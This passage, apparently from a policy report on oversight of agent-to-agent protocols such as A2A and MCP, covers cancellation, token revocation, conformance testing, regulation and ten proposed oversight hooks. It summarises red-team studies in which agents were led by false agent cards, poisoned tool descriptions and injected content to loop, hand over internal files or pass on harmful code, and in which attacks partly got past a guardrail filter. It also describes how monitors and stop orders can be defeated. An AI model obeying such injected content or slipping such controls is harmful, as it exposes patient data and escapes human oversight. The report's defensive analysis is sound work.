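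Changing the protocol alone would leave many of the risks in place. Li and colleagues attacked a system built from the A2A project's sample code. Besides false cards, they tested five kinds of attack, including endless loops, requests for internal files and harmful code in results, and all five succeeded in every trial. They then recreated three of the five without A2A, in an agent-building framework called LangGraph, and those also succeeded every time. On a rival protocol, all six kinds of attack succeeded in at least 98% of trials. Sample code is likely to be less secure than a finished product, so these rates are a poor guide to how often attacks on real companies would succeed.

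Agents can be vulnerable even without an agent-to-agent protocol. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 test, attacks on agents browsing the web partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. The agents often failed to complete the attacker's task, but because they lacked the skill rather than because they had good defences.

The wording of the protocol still matters, because a better model can't be relied on to make up for a missing rule. *MCPSecBench* (2025) found that attacks on MCP's protocol layer succeeded every time on all three platforms it tested. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared older and newer models on WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents. Newer models often resisted misleading descriptions better, but attacks on weaknesses in the protocol still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

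A general-purpose filter cannot reliably stop these attacks either. Li and colleagues added a commercial one, NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, and retested four attacks that had always succeeded. Requests for internal files then succeeded only 23% to 48% of the time, but harmful code in results still got through at least 91% of the time. The filter sat between the user and the system, so it was poorly placed to check what the agents sent one another.

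The evidence suggests that the clearest real incidents came from how protocols were implemented, while the risks that are hardest to remove come from connecting agents at all. A new rule in the protocol text can improve many products at once, but it can't make an outside agent honest.

### Evidence that would favour private integrations

None of these experiments compares A2A with a private integration that does the same job. A fair test would use the same models, tasks, data and permissions with both, and give attackers equal time to adapt to each. It would also need to separate the private format from the other advantages that private integrations often have:

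| Arrangement | Partners | Message content |
|---|---|---|
| Private integration | Fixed list | Fixed fields |
| A2A, restricted | Same fixed list | Same fixed fields |
| A2A, known partners | Same fixed list | Free text allowed |
| A2A, open | Anyone | Free text allowed |

If the private integration were safer than open A2A but no safer than restricted A2A, the benefit would come from the partner list and the fixed fields rather than from the integration being private. Companies can have both of those features without giving up the common protocol.

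The test would need about 2,300 independent attempts on each arrangement to distinguish reliably between attack success rates of 2% and 1%, whereas each figure in Malla and Siby's comparison is based on 36 runs. It should also run for at least a year and record how long companies take to notice and fix flaws, because private code may be safe at first but then go unmaintained.

Insurers could add evidence from real incidents if they recorded which kind of connection an attacker used and how many connections of each kind their customers had. They would also need to record how many organisations each incident affected, because private integrations could lead to more incidents overall but none as large as the one at Change Healthcare.

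## Pausing, cancelling and revoking

No defence against attacks or errors works every time, so people also need a way to stop agents that are already working. Suppose the clinic's server takes ten minutes to answer the search for physiotherapy notes. At 10:23, three minutes after the request was sent, Dana Cole, the hospital's scheduling clerk, notices that she chose the wrong patient. If the work continues, the insurer will receive the notes of someone who never needed a scan.

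Preventing that takes five steps:

1. The hospital finds the right task at the insurer, "auth-771".
2. The stop order reaches every agent involved. The insurer has to pass it to the records company, which has to pass it to the search tool.
3. Each of them stops working.
4. The credentials issued for the request expire, so an agent that missed the order can't carry on.
5. Each company confirms that it has stopped, or reports what it had already done.

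The hospital can do only the first of these without anyone else's cooperation.

### Cancelling a task in A2A

The hospital can list its unfinished tasks at the insurer, pick out "auth-771" and send a cancel request. Under the A2A Protocol specification, the insurer's server then tries to cancel the task, but the attempt may fail because the work has finished or the agent can't stop at that stage. If it succeeds, the hospital gets the task back with the state "cancelled".

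That state describes only the insurer's task. The cancel operation doesn't require the insurer's agent to cancel "rec-305", the task it started at the records company, and the hospital can't cancel a task it doesn't know about. So the insurer could correctly report "cancelled" while the clinic was still preparing the notes.

Disconnecting the hospital's agent wouldn't help either, because an A2A task continues whether or not anyone is connected to it. This is useful when a network fails briefly during a long job, but the insurer's agent also keeps working after the hospital has switched its own agent off.

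The order of the steps also matters, because an A2A server must reject requests that lack valid credentials. If the hospital's security team revokes the agent's login first, nobody can use that login to find or cancel the agent's tasks. The hospital needs a second login for a supervisor, which the insurer must allow to manage the same tasks.

If Cole is unsure whether the order to cancel arrived, she can safely send it again, but she may not learn whether the task was cancelled or finished. Once the insurer has deleted the task, its server can reply "task not found" in either case.

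Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, a page from an agent framework's manual, describes a cancel command that doesn't work on remote agents. Anduril's *CancelTask* describes a defence company's system in which an agent that can't cancel a task must report this and explain why. A2A also requires an error message when cancellation fails, but the message can be generic.

### Pausing a task

A2A has no pause command. Only the remote agent can pause a task, by changing the task's state to "input required" or "authorisation required". When the agent needs authorisation, such as approval for a destructive action, the hospital can grant it, correct the request or refuse. Ghumare adds that the change of state doesn't authorise anything by itself, and that a credential obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages.

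The insurer still decides which actions need approval, and an agent can comply with the protocol without ever pausing. The agent may also ask someone other than the hospital for approval. Once it has the credential, it can resume without waiting to hear from the hospital, so Cole's screen could still show "authorisation required" after the work has resumed. A pause also covers only one task, so the records company could keep searching throughout.

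These states are therefore useful as approval points that the insurer's developers planned in advance, but Cole can't use them to halt the work at 10:23.

### Cancelling a tool call in MCP

The last hand-off in the chain, from the records agent to the search tool, uses MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) sets the rules for ordinary calls. Over the web, the agent cancels a call by closing the connection that would carry the response. The server should then stop work on the call, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or can't cancel the call.

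For longer jobs, a server can create a task that the agent checks on later. *Tasks*, the Model Context Protocol document that defines this extension, requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation request, but the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

| | How the client cancels | Effect of closing the connection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A task | Cancel request | None | The task's updated state, or an error |
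| Ordinary MCP call over the web | Closes the connection | Cancels the call | None |
| MCP task | Cancel request | None | An empty acknowledgement |

A security team that simply cut the records agent's connections would therefore cancel its ordinary tool calls but leave its MCP tasks running.

MCP gives only weak confirmation of a cancellation, whether of an ordinary call or a task. After an ordinary call is cancelled, the server shouldn't send a result, and the client should ignore one that arrives late. This keeps the software from acting on a result that is no longer needed, but a late result may be the only sign that the tool did the work anyway, so the records company should at least log it. With a task, the agent may delete its own record of the task as soon as it sends the cancel request, although the task could still end as "completed".

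Finding the right task has also become harder. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed the command for listing tasks, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, so a supervisor without a task's identifier can't ask the server what is running.

Killing a program while it is updating a patient's record could leave the record half changed, so there is a good technical reason not to force a tool to stop. The Ruby software kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) relies on long-running tools to check whether a client has cancelled. If a developer forgets to write that check, the tool runs to the end. Time limits offer some protection, and MCP recommends a maximum duration for every request, even when the tool is still reporting progress.

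### When a revoked credential stops working

Revoking credentials could stop an agent that never receives the order, but often not immediately. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it. If the hospital revoked its token for this request at 10:23, the insurer might still accept it until it expires at 10:25.

A token revoked at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left. That is two and a half minutes for a five-minute token, but two months for the four-month tokens that members of the OpenID Foundation have seen in use.

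Revoking the first token also doesn't automatically revoke the tokens the insurer and the records company obtained in exchange for it. The IETF's token exchange standard treats each exchange as a single event that creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. The companies could agree that no token in the chain may outlast the one before it. All of them would then expire by 10:25, even if the stop order got no further than the insurer.

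Short token lifetimes make an agent dependent on the login server. An agent with five-minute tokens needs about 60 of them for a five-hour job, and an outage at the server would soon stop its work. Alternatively, each service can check every request with the login server, which makes revocation almost immediate but delays each request and still depends on that server.

Neither method would necessarily stop the clinic from sending the patient's notes. The clinic accepted the search at 10:20, when the token was valid, and will answer at 10:30, five minutes after the token expires. It will send the notes then unless it first checks the token again.

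### What a stop order can't undo

Once the clinic has sent the notes, cancelling the task changes only its state. The hospital can ask the other companies to delete their copies, but it can't check that they have found every one, and employees who have read the notes may still remember what they contained.

Payments are a little easier to reverse, because the recipient can send the money back. But a refund is a second transaction, and the recipient has to agree to it unless a bank or court can compel it. Meanwhile, as Reid and colleagues point out, the other company may have shipped goods, set aside stock or hired subcontractors.

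Stopping a task halfway can also leave related commitments in place. If the furniture maker cancels the order for 500 chairs but not the freight booking, a lorry will turn up with nothing to collect. The furniture maker's agent has to know which later steps to reverse, and the freight company may charge for the cancellation.

Companies can reduce the problem by splitting an irreversible action in two and leaving the irreversible part until last. Hotels do this when they place a hold on a guest's card and collect the money later, since releasing a hold is much simpler than arranging a refund. Similarly, the records company could first report that it has found a patient's notes for a particular period, and send them only after the insurer confirms that it still needs them.

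### A spending limit checked only once

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Before the deal closes, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its permissions system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. The company's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

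Suppose the price was $14,000. Three safeguards could have prevented the purchase:

| Safeguard | Would it have worked? | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rechecks its limit just before committing | Yes | Usually less than a second |
| A person approves the deal | Yes, if the person knows the intended limit | Minutes to days |
| A clearance period lets the buyer withdraw | Yes, if someone notices the deal in time | The full period, for every deal |

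Rechecking takes so little effort that agents should do it before every commitment. The limit could still change in the short gap between the check and the signature. The permissions system could narrow this gap by issuing a single-use approval for exactly $14,000 that expires after 30 seconds. The seller might also want proof of the agent's authority, but the buyer wouldn't want to reveal how much it is willing to pay. Reid and colleagues suggest using claims that the other side can verify without seeing the details, so the seller would learn only that the agent may spend $14,000.

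But a recheck enforces whatever limit is on file. If the agent had closed the deal on the first day, it would have found the mistaken $20,000 limit and gone ahead. A person might have noticed that the price was too high.

Requiring human approval for every action takes a lot of time. At ten minutes each, approving 200 purchases a day would take about 33 hours of work. If only the 5% above a certain value needed approval, the work would take less than two hours, and reviewers would be less likely to approve purchases without reading them. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of threshold. Irreversible actions below the threshold, such as releasing medical notes, should also need approval.

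Clearance periods don't require anyone to act on a normal deal, but they delay every deal. These delays can add up to three days if the hardware seller can't order parts until its own 24-hour period ends, and the parts maker and its supplier then have to wait out their own periods in turn. The three companies could run the periods at the same time, but a late withdrawal by the buyer would then disrupt all three deals. Free withdrawal can also be abused, because an agent could reserve the same hardware from five sellers and cancel four of the orders. A clearance period therefore suits large purchases that aren't urgent, but would be a poor choice for a scan that a patient needs today.

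### Stopping agents inside one organisation

Pausing, cancelling and revoking are much simpler when one organisation runs every agent, because it doesn't need to find out which other companies are involved or persuade them to cooperate. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every job that produces model output on the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. If Control Room itself goes down, model output stops as well.

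The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes a person or system to decide to intervene after a problem starts. The original scan exchange, from the hospital's request to the clinic's answer, took six seconds, so it could have run five times before the system stopped it. Halting a model's output also doesn't undo actions it has already taken. Fast exchanges need checks before the model acts, because a stop order would arrive too late.

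To build something similar, the hospital, the insurer and the clinic would have to give one body the power to halt all their agents. They would also need an exception for urgent requests when that system fails.

### Five levels of control over a drone

Outsiders can also have partial control. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard that lets one country's or manufacturer's ground station work with another's drone, defines five levels:

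1. The station receives the drone's sensor data indirectly, through another system.
2. It receives the data directly from the drone.
3. It controls the payload, such as a camera, but not the flight.
4. It controls the flight, except for launch and recovery.
5. It controls everything, including launch and recovery.

A station requests a level of control, and the software on the drone's side grants or refuses it. One unit can fly the drone while another points the camera, with each unit's permissions known in advance.

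A2A gives the hospital roughly the second level, since it receives updates and results directly and can request a cancellation, though the request may fail. Companies could agree to allow more control. For example, the insurer could let the hospital pause any task the hospital had started, and let a regulator halt all decisions about scans, without showing its approval rules to either.

The comparison has limits, because a drone is a single machine and doesn't hand its mission to another company's drone. But drones commonly carry instructions for what to do if they lose radio contact, such as returning to base. A2A sets no equivalent rule for an agent that loses contact with its client.

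### Epic's disconnection of Particle customers

A company that can cut others off may use that power to protect people, to hurt a competitor, or both. In March 2024, Epic, a hospital software supplier, stopped answering record requests from some customers of Particle Health, which connects health companies to the Carequality network. Epic alleged that some of these customers had claimed to need records for treatment when they were not treating the patients. It also filed a formal dispute with Carequality.

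Particle sued Epic in a federal court in New York that September. It alleged that Epic was using its control over hospital records to keep Particle out of the market for software that gives insurers access to those records, where Epic also sells a product. Epic denied this. In September 2025, the judge dismissed some of Particle's claims but allowed its main monopolisation claims to proceed. The judge found that the allegations behind those claims could amount to a violation of antitrust law if true, but did not decide whether they were true.

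Epic may have had good grounds for suspicion and also a commercial reason to act on them. If the customers were misusing records, a quick disconnection was the right response, because nobody can recall records once they have been sent. But a small company can lose its clients during a disconnection even if it later wins in court, and any doctors who relied on those connections would lose access to records they needed for treatment.

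The same conflict could easily arise between agents. An insurer that owned a records company could refuse requests from a rival's agent on security grounds, and an outsider couldn't tell whether security was the real reason. One compromise would let a company disconnect another immediately, but only for a few days unless a neutral body extended it. The companies would have to agree on that body in advance, since the court took almost a year just to decide which of Particle's claims could go ahead.

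## Mandatory clauses, conformance testing and enforcement

The companies in the scan case could agree to keep audit trails, pass on trace identifiers and obey one another's stop orders. A standard could save them the negotiation by requiring these things of everyone. But the standard works only if its wording is binding and somebody checks that companies comply.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Most internet standards use the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY as a 1997 IETF document defined them. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may ignore for a valid reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks something optional. A later IETF document added that the words have these meanings only in capitals.

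A SHOULD clause is weaker in practice than its wording suggests. A records company needs a good reason to skip one, but it doesn't have to write the reason down or tell its partners. The partners therefore can't know whether the company considered the clause carefully or never read it.

A MUST can also be conditional. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, a login server SHOULD include its own name in certain replies, and the client MUST check the name if it is there. If the server leaves it out, the client has nothing to check, and neither of them has broken a MUST.

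### Oversight clauses in A2A and MCP

The table classifies the main oversight provisions, as A2A Protocol words them in version 1.0 and Model Context Protocol (2026) in the July revision.

| Protocol | Provision | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Encrypt traffic in production | MUST |
| A2A | Authenticate every request | MUST |
| A2A | Keep credentials and personal data out of logs, unless the log needs and protects them | MUST |
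| A2A | Log security events, such as failed logins | SHOULD |
| A2A | Provide audit trails for sensitive operations | SHOULD |
| A2A | Monitor for unusual patterns | SHOULD |
| A2A | Have a way to revoke credentials | SHOULD |
| A2A | Sign the agent card | MAY |
| MCP | Put the method and the tool's name in the web headers | Required |
| MCP | Let clients look up the server's identity and capabilities | MUST |
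| MCP | Identify the client in every request | SHOULD |
| MCP | Pass on trace identifiers | Documented convention |
| MCP | Send log messages to the client | Deprecated |

A2A Protocol's 2025 guidance made encryption a MUST and distributed tracing a SHOULD. Encryption is still required and tracing is still only recommended, though the recommendation is formally slightly weaker because *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* now uses a lower-case "should". The specification itself lists tracing among its general aims.

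MCP's convention gives the trace fields standard names. Model Context Protocol explains that if developers chose different names, traces would break and investigators couldn't match up the logs. The convention helps companies that already want to trace their requests, but doesn't require anyone to trace them. MCP's old logging feature will keep working for at least twelve months, the minimum notice that Model Context Protocol (2026) now promises before removing anything.

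An A2A agent that keeps no log breaks none of the MUSTs in the table, because the only one about logs limits what they may contain. Under a similar MCP rule, a server MUST NOT send log messages about a request unless the client asked for them. Both rules are sensible because they protect privacy and reduce traffic. But the protocols have much stricter requirements for protecting the two parties to an exchange than for leaving evidence for anyone else. Both parties want encryption for their own sake, while an audit trail mostly helps investigators, who aren't involved when developers write the standard.

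### How closely MCP software follows the specification

Developers usually build on a software kit that handles the protocol for them. MCP has official kits in ten programming languages, and a gap in one of them can end up in every product built with it. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, compared all ten with the specification of mid-2025:

1. They divided the specification into 275 clauses. Of these, 59 were unconditional MUSTs, 78 were MUSTs that applied only in certain conditions, and 138 were weaker.
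2. A program reduced each kit's code to a list of the actions it could take and the conditions that triggered them.
3. For each clause, a language model searched the list, read the relevant code and judged whether the kit did what the clause said.
4. For each gap, a model judged whether an attacker could use it to control the content or the timing of a message.

The model flagged 1,270 gaps in 2,750 checks of the ten kits (46%), ranging from 80 in the Go kit to more than 200 in the PHP kit. Human reviewers examined 400 of its verdicts. About 14% of the gaps it reported were false alarms, and 13.5% of the clauses it had passed were missing from the kits. These errors roughly cancel out, so the total is probably about right.

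An MCP server that offers to report changes to its tools SHOULD notify its clients when the list changes. The TypeScript kit sent this notice. The Python kit had a function for sending it but never called it when a tool changed, so a company could approve a tool and get no warning when its description later changed.

In Yang and colleagues' data, the kits failed about 47% of the checks on MCP's unconditional MUSTs and 46% of the checks on everything else. This is evidence against their view that developers tend to follow mandatory clauses and that MCP's many optional clauses are to blame. Changing a SHOULD to a MUST would therefore probably not have closed many gaps on its own. Some of these clauses may be easier to satisfy in the finished product than in the kit, so products could do better than the kits they use.

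The security findings are less certain. The model rated 1,265 of the 1,270 gaps as potentially exploitable, so its ratings do little to separate serious gaps from trivial ones. Yang and colleagues reported 26 gaps to the maintainers, who acknowledged 20 and gave five of them high priority. Most of the reports did not describe an attack, so the replies are mainly evidence that the kits departed from the specification.

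The whole analysis cost $542, or about 20 cents a check, so cost is no longer a good reason not to compare software with its standard.

### Conformance tests for agents

MCP's maintainers were already working on conformance tests, which check whether software follows the standard, and they invited Yang and colleagues to contribute. A proposal that changes the protocol's visible behaviour now can't become final until it has a test. MCP also requires a file that links each MUST and SHOULD in the proposal to a check or a documented exclusion. According to the summary of a conference talk by Carleton (2026), an engineer at Anthropic, the July revision was the first to follow this rule.

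The rule covers SHOULDs as well as MUSTs, which is an improvement because the maintainers have to record which recommendations they don't test. But it applies to new proposals, so some older clauses may have no test.

Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* ranks software development kits partly by their conformance test results. A kit needs a score of 100% for the first tier and 80% for the second, while the third has no minimum. The score excludes pending and skipped tests, so a kit can score 100% without following every clause. Carleton's talk also introduced hosted tests for products already in use, which matter because a company can build a faulty product with a perfect kit.

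A2A has an official test suite too. Developers can run the suite against a live server, and it puts mandatory requirements in a separate category, according to the documentation of *a2a elixir*, an independent A2A kit. New requirements take time to reach products. Ghumare reports that the JavaScript kit's final release for A2A 1.0 came four months after the specification was frozen.

Some oversight clauses are much easier to test than others. A test program can try to connect without encryption, or with a bad password, and see whether the agent refuses. To test tracing, it could pose as the hospital and send the insurer's agent a request, then pose as the records company and check whether the request it receives from the agent carries the same trace identifier. But no exchange of messages can prove that the insurer keeps an audit trail, so someone has to ask for the records or inspect the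 system.

### Certified health records and eClinicalWorks

The US has had a certification program for health record software since 2010. Approved laboratories test each product against federal criteria, and a certification body issues the certificate. Suppliers don't have to take part, but most do because hospitals and doctors have needed certified software to qualify for certain federal payments. Certification has not guaranteed good data, since certified products have produced patient summaries with errors.

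In May 2017, eClinicalWorks, a supplier of health record software, agreed to pay $155 million to settle US Justice Department allegations that it had cheated on tests of its software. One test required the software to handle standard drug codes. The department alleged that the company typed the 16 codes used in the test directly into the software instead of making it able to look up any code in a full database. The department also alleged that the software's audit log didn't accurately record what users did. eClinicalWorks did not admit wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations.

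A supplier that knows a test's contents in advance can write code that complies only during the test. MCP's conformance tests are public, which helps developers find their mistakes but would also make this kind of cheating easier. Testers can make it harder by using new values each time and by testing the product that customers actually use.

eClinicalWorks's software had passed certification. The case began with a whistleblower, a software technician who had worked for New York City. The government could demand money because doctors had relied on the certificate to claim federal payments, so a false certificate could lead to false claims. A company that cheated on an A2A test today would risk its reputation and perhaps a contract dispute, but no public payment depends on the result.

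In December 2025 the US health department proposed shrinking the programme by removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revising seven, to give suppliers more flexibility and to focus on data exchange through FHIR. King & Spalding's *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives these totals but does not show whether they include the criteria on audit logs. It was published in January, a month before the deadline for comments, so its totals describe the proposal, not a final rule. If the audit-log criteria were removed, hospitals would still have to record activity under HIPAA, but they could no longer rely on a certificate to show that a product can do so.

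### The penalty for withholding data

A 2016 law also penalises refusal to share data in health care. It bars software suppliers, exchange networks and health-care providers from "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information, unless another law requires them or an exception applies. Suppliers and networks face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and providers can lose some of their Medicare payments.

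King & Spalding reports that, under official guidance, interfering with automation, including "agentic artificial intelligence", could count as information blocking. The December proposal would add autonomous AI systems to the definitions in the information-blocking rule and narrow some of the rule's exceptions.

A clinic that turns away an unfamiliar agent may therefore have to show that its refusal fits an exception, such as those for privacy and security. This makes it harder for a large supplier to shut out a competitor, as Particle accuses Epic of doing. But the rule also gives clinics a reason to answer agents' requests before they can monitor those agents well. A similar duty for agents in general would need a clear exception for partners that fail to identify themselves or keep records.

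### Military certification and the eight unassessed changes

The US military's own certifier, the Joint Interoperability Test Command, tests whether systems bought by different services can exchange information and use it in operations. A new system normally needs the command's certification before it enters service, although it can sometimes operate for a limited time without it.

Systems keep changing after they enter service, and testing may not keep up. GAO's *Close Air Support* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, examined the digital systems that ground troops and aircrews use when aircraft attack targets close to friendly forces. The Department of Defense had approved ten changes to close gaps between these systems but had made limited progress implementing them. It had formally assessed only two, at joint and multinational events.

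Neither assessment replicated the capabilities of a near-peer adversary, an enemy with forces of comparable strength that might jam or intercept the signals. GAO found that the department lacked this evidence that the other eight changes worked, not that they had failed. In one such mission in Afghanistan in 2014, a US B-1 bomber killed five American soldiers after the people involved lost track of friendly positions and used inaccurate target information. The department accepted all 11 of GAO's recommendations, which also covered training.

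Conformance tests for agents have the same weakness if the test program only simulates honest partners and a working network. An insurer's agent could pass every test and still hand over a patient's history to a persuasive stranger, or lose its audit trail when the logging service fails.

### Who could enforce agent standards

| Enforcer | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Refuse a certification mark or lower a kit's ranking | It can't fine companies, and its members sell the products |
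| Buyer | Put the requirements in a contract and withhold payment | Small buyers have little bargaining power |
| Platform | Refuse to connect an agent that fails the tests | It may favour its own products |
| Regulator | Demand records and impose fines | It acts slowly, and only within its legal powers |

A foundation can use a certification mark to encourage suppliers to follow a standard. The Linux Foundation's cloud-computing arm lets suppliers call a product "Certified Kubernetes" only if it passes conformance tests for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers. The Agentic AI Foundation could offer a similar mark for agents. The mark would work best for behaviour that software can test, and less well for audit trails.

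Buyers can go further and ask for the right to inspect logs. But a hospital's contract with the insurer wouldn't bind the records company unless it required the insurer to impose the same terms on its suppliers. A government that buys from thousands of companies has much more influence than one hospital.

Platforms can act fastest but may be reluctant to. King & Spalding explains that Carequality and TEFCA set the rules for exchanging records but leave the intermediaries that connect members to vet and monitor them. Each intermediary therefore has to police its own customers. Health Gorilla, which denies Epic's allegations, is one such intermediary.

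Enforcement is stronger when regulators, testing laboratories and buyers act together. Health-care certification worked as an incentive because a regulator wrote the criteria, laboratories ran the tests and a large public buyer made payments depend on the result.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some oversight features, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. High-risk uses include pricing individuals' health insurance and deciding who qualifies for public health services. A private insurer's agent that only approves scans may not count as high-risk.

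The developer of a high-risk system must build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Both the developer and the organisation must keep logs for at least six months. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small companies).

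The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The duties fit a single system better than a chain of agents. A company has to keep only the logs it controls, and the Act sets no common format or trace identifier for joining them to another company's logs. The Act does require the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of components or services, covering the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. This requirement could help an insurer that chose its records company in advance, but would be hard to apply to an agent that finds its suppliers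 as it works.

### The US AI Agent Standards Initiative

The United States has taken a voluntary approach. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and to research agents' security and identity. The announcement doesn't mention audit trails or ways to stop an agent.

NIST began the initiative by asking for comments on agent security by 9 March and on its identity concept paper by 2 April. It also planned listening sessions from April on what holds back AI adoption in particular sectors. The identity work has since led to two blog posts and plans for a practice guide. NIST writes standards but doesn't enforce them, so its guidance would become binding only if a regulator adopted it or if buyers, including federal agencies, wrote it into their contracts.

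## Oversight features to require in an agent-to-agent standard

A2A already requires every company that uses it to encrypt traffic and check logins. The failures in the scan case, in hospitals and on warships suggest ten more oversight features. A useful standard wouldn't require everyone to adopt all ten, because some are far more burdensome than others and some have little evidence behind them.

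| Hook | Failure it addresses | Status in A2A and MCP | Who bears the cost | How it could be defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable agent and principal | Logs don't distinguish an agent from a person or from another agent | A2A requires a login but accepts shared keys; MCP clients "should" identify themselves | The agent's operator | A hijacked agent still holds a valid key |
| Delegation record that narrows permissions | Nobody knows who passed the work on, and later agents hold more power than they need | In neither; login tokens can carry it | Every company in the chain | A company starts a new chain in its own name |
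| Declared purpose | Data released for one reason serves another | No standard field in either | The requester, who reveals its reasons | The requester lies |
| Persistent trace identifier | Investigators can't join two companies' logs | A2A recommends it; MCP has a naming convention | Mostly the developers of software kits | A company starts a new trace |
| Signed event records | A company alters its records or denies them | In neither; A2A recommends audit trails | Every company, in storage and key management | A company signs a false entry or writes none |
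| Data provenance | A guess looks like a fact | Optional free-form metadata | The company that produces the result | An agent omits a source, or nobody reads the list |
| Approval states | An irreversible action goes ahead unseen | A2A has them, but the receiving agent decides when to pause; MCP leaves approval to the calling software | Reviewers, and whoever has to wait | A tired reviewer approves everything |
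| Acknowledged cancellation | Work continues down the chain after a stop order | A2A reports on one task; MCP confirms at most that the request arrived | Developers of long-running tools | A company confirms and carries on |
| Monitoring status | A broken monitor looks like a quiet day | In neither | The gateway's operator | The signal reads "on" while the monitor misses messages |
| Incident contact | Whoever finds a fault doesn't know whom to call | In neither; even the company name is optional in A2A | The agent's operator | Nobody answers |

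Staffing costs much more than storage. If the extra fields added a kilobyte to each message, a company with a million messages a day would accumulate about 2.2 terabytes over six years, which is cheap to store. A phone line staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time jobs.

The company that pays for an oversight feature is often not the one that benefits from it. For example, a delegation record kept by the records company mostly helps the hospital. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem with shared resources: a company whose agents limit their use soon loses out to companies whose agents don't. They conclude that voluntary restraint fails and that the shared rules have to enforce the limits. Disclosure probably has the same problem, since a company that documents everything pays for work its rivals skip.

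A dishonest company could defeat most of these features. They work better against accidents, which caused the problem in the scan case, and against lies that another company's records contradict.

### One message with all ten hooks

At 10:20:02 the insurer's agent asked the records company for "recent" notes. With the full set of oversight features, its message could look like the one below. The field names are invented, and the comments after the slashes are for human readers.

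```text
{
  "messageId": "m-9",
  "parts": [ { "data": {
      "request": "physiotherapy notes",
      "memberId": "8841",
      "from": "2026-10-01",
      "to": "2026-12-01" } } ],
  "metadata": { "https://health.example/oversight/v1": {

    "agent": "approval-agent",           // identity
    "principal": "Example Insurance",

    "delegation": {                      // delegation record
      "path": ["scheduling-agent", "approval-agent"],
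      "token": "token-5c1",
      "mayRead": "physiotherapy notes, member 8841",
      "expires": "2026-12-01T10:25:00Z" },

    "purpose": "payment",                // declared purpose

    "trace": "7c1e",                     // trace identifier
    "step": "b4",
    "previousStep": "a1",

    "sources": {                         // data provenance
      "from": "insurer's six-week rule" },

    "confirmBefore": "release of notes", // approval state

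    "onCancel": {                        // cancellation
      "replyWithinSeconds": 60,
      "reportOnwardTasks": true },

    "monitor": {                         // monitoring status
      "state": "on",
      "lastTest": "2026-12-01T10:19:30Z" },

    "incidentContact": "+1 555 0100",    // incident contact

    "signature": "9f3a..."               // signed record
  } }
}
```

The names in the message are only claims until the records company checks them against the token in the HTTP header. The "mayRead" line limits which permissions the records agent can pass on. The agent may give the search tool the same permission or a narrower one, but not access to the patient's whole record.

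The "confirmBefore" line makes the records agent pause and restate what it is about to send. If Dana Cole cancels at 10:23, the "onCancel" lines require the records company to report within a minute what happened to its own task and to the search it started. The signature covers the whole message, so the insurer can't later deny what it asked for.

A line giving the start date would have prevented the refusal, but that line is ordinary data, not one of the ten hooks. If the insurer's agent had still written "recent", either the restatement or provenance on the insurer's reply to the hospital could have exposed the mistake.

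### What the standards bodies and researchers propose

Work on identity is furthest along. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing login standards to agents and defines no new protocol. WIMSE, an IETF working group on software identity, has adopted the draft and continues it under another name. The IETF slides that introduced the draft in March propose SSF and CAEP for monitoring, two OpenID standards that let one service warn another that a login has changed or ended. They would help more with revocation than with judging an agent's behaviour. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) deals with the harder case of agents in different organisations.

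A company also has to decide whose credentials to trust. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) recommends signed descriptions of agents and tools, traceable to an authority that both sides trust, and permissions that narrow with each handoff between agents. It suggests the foundation's own OpenID Federation standard as one way to distribute that trust.

Audit is at a much earlier stage. The IETF agenda for November's AUDIT session covered privacy, three use cases, a draft charter and the difference between logging and auditing. The chairs ruled out presentations of solutions. Lotfi and Karim cite academic proposals for agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, but say these mechanisms are neither standardised nor mandatory, cost money and reduce privacy. Reid and colleagues go further, proposing signed log segments linked by a shared identity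 system. They also propose that both agents acknowledge the terms in a structured form before they commit to a deal.

Participants discussed stopping agents at a July session in Vienna on whether to form an IETF working group called agentproto. According to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), the proponents gave the example of a business traveller who wants to "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", an order that has to pass through several companies. One participant observed that a session is easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available. Another asked who would answer for an agent's actions after its session had ended and its credentials had expired. In a show of hands, participants favoured forming a group by 154 to 51 but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38.

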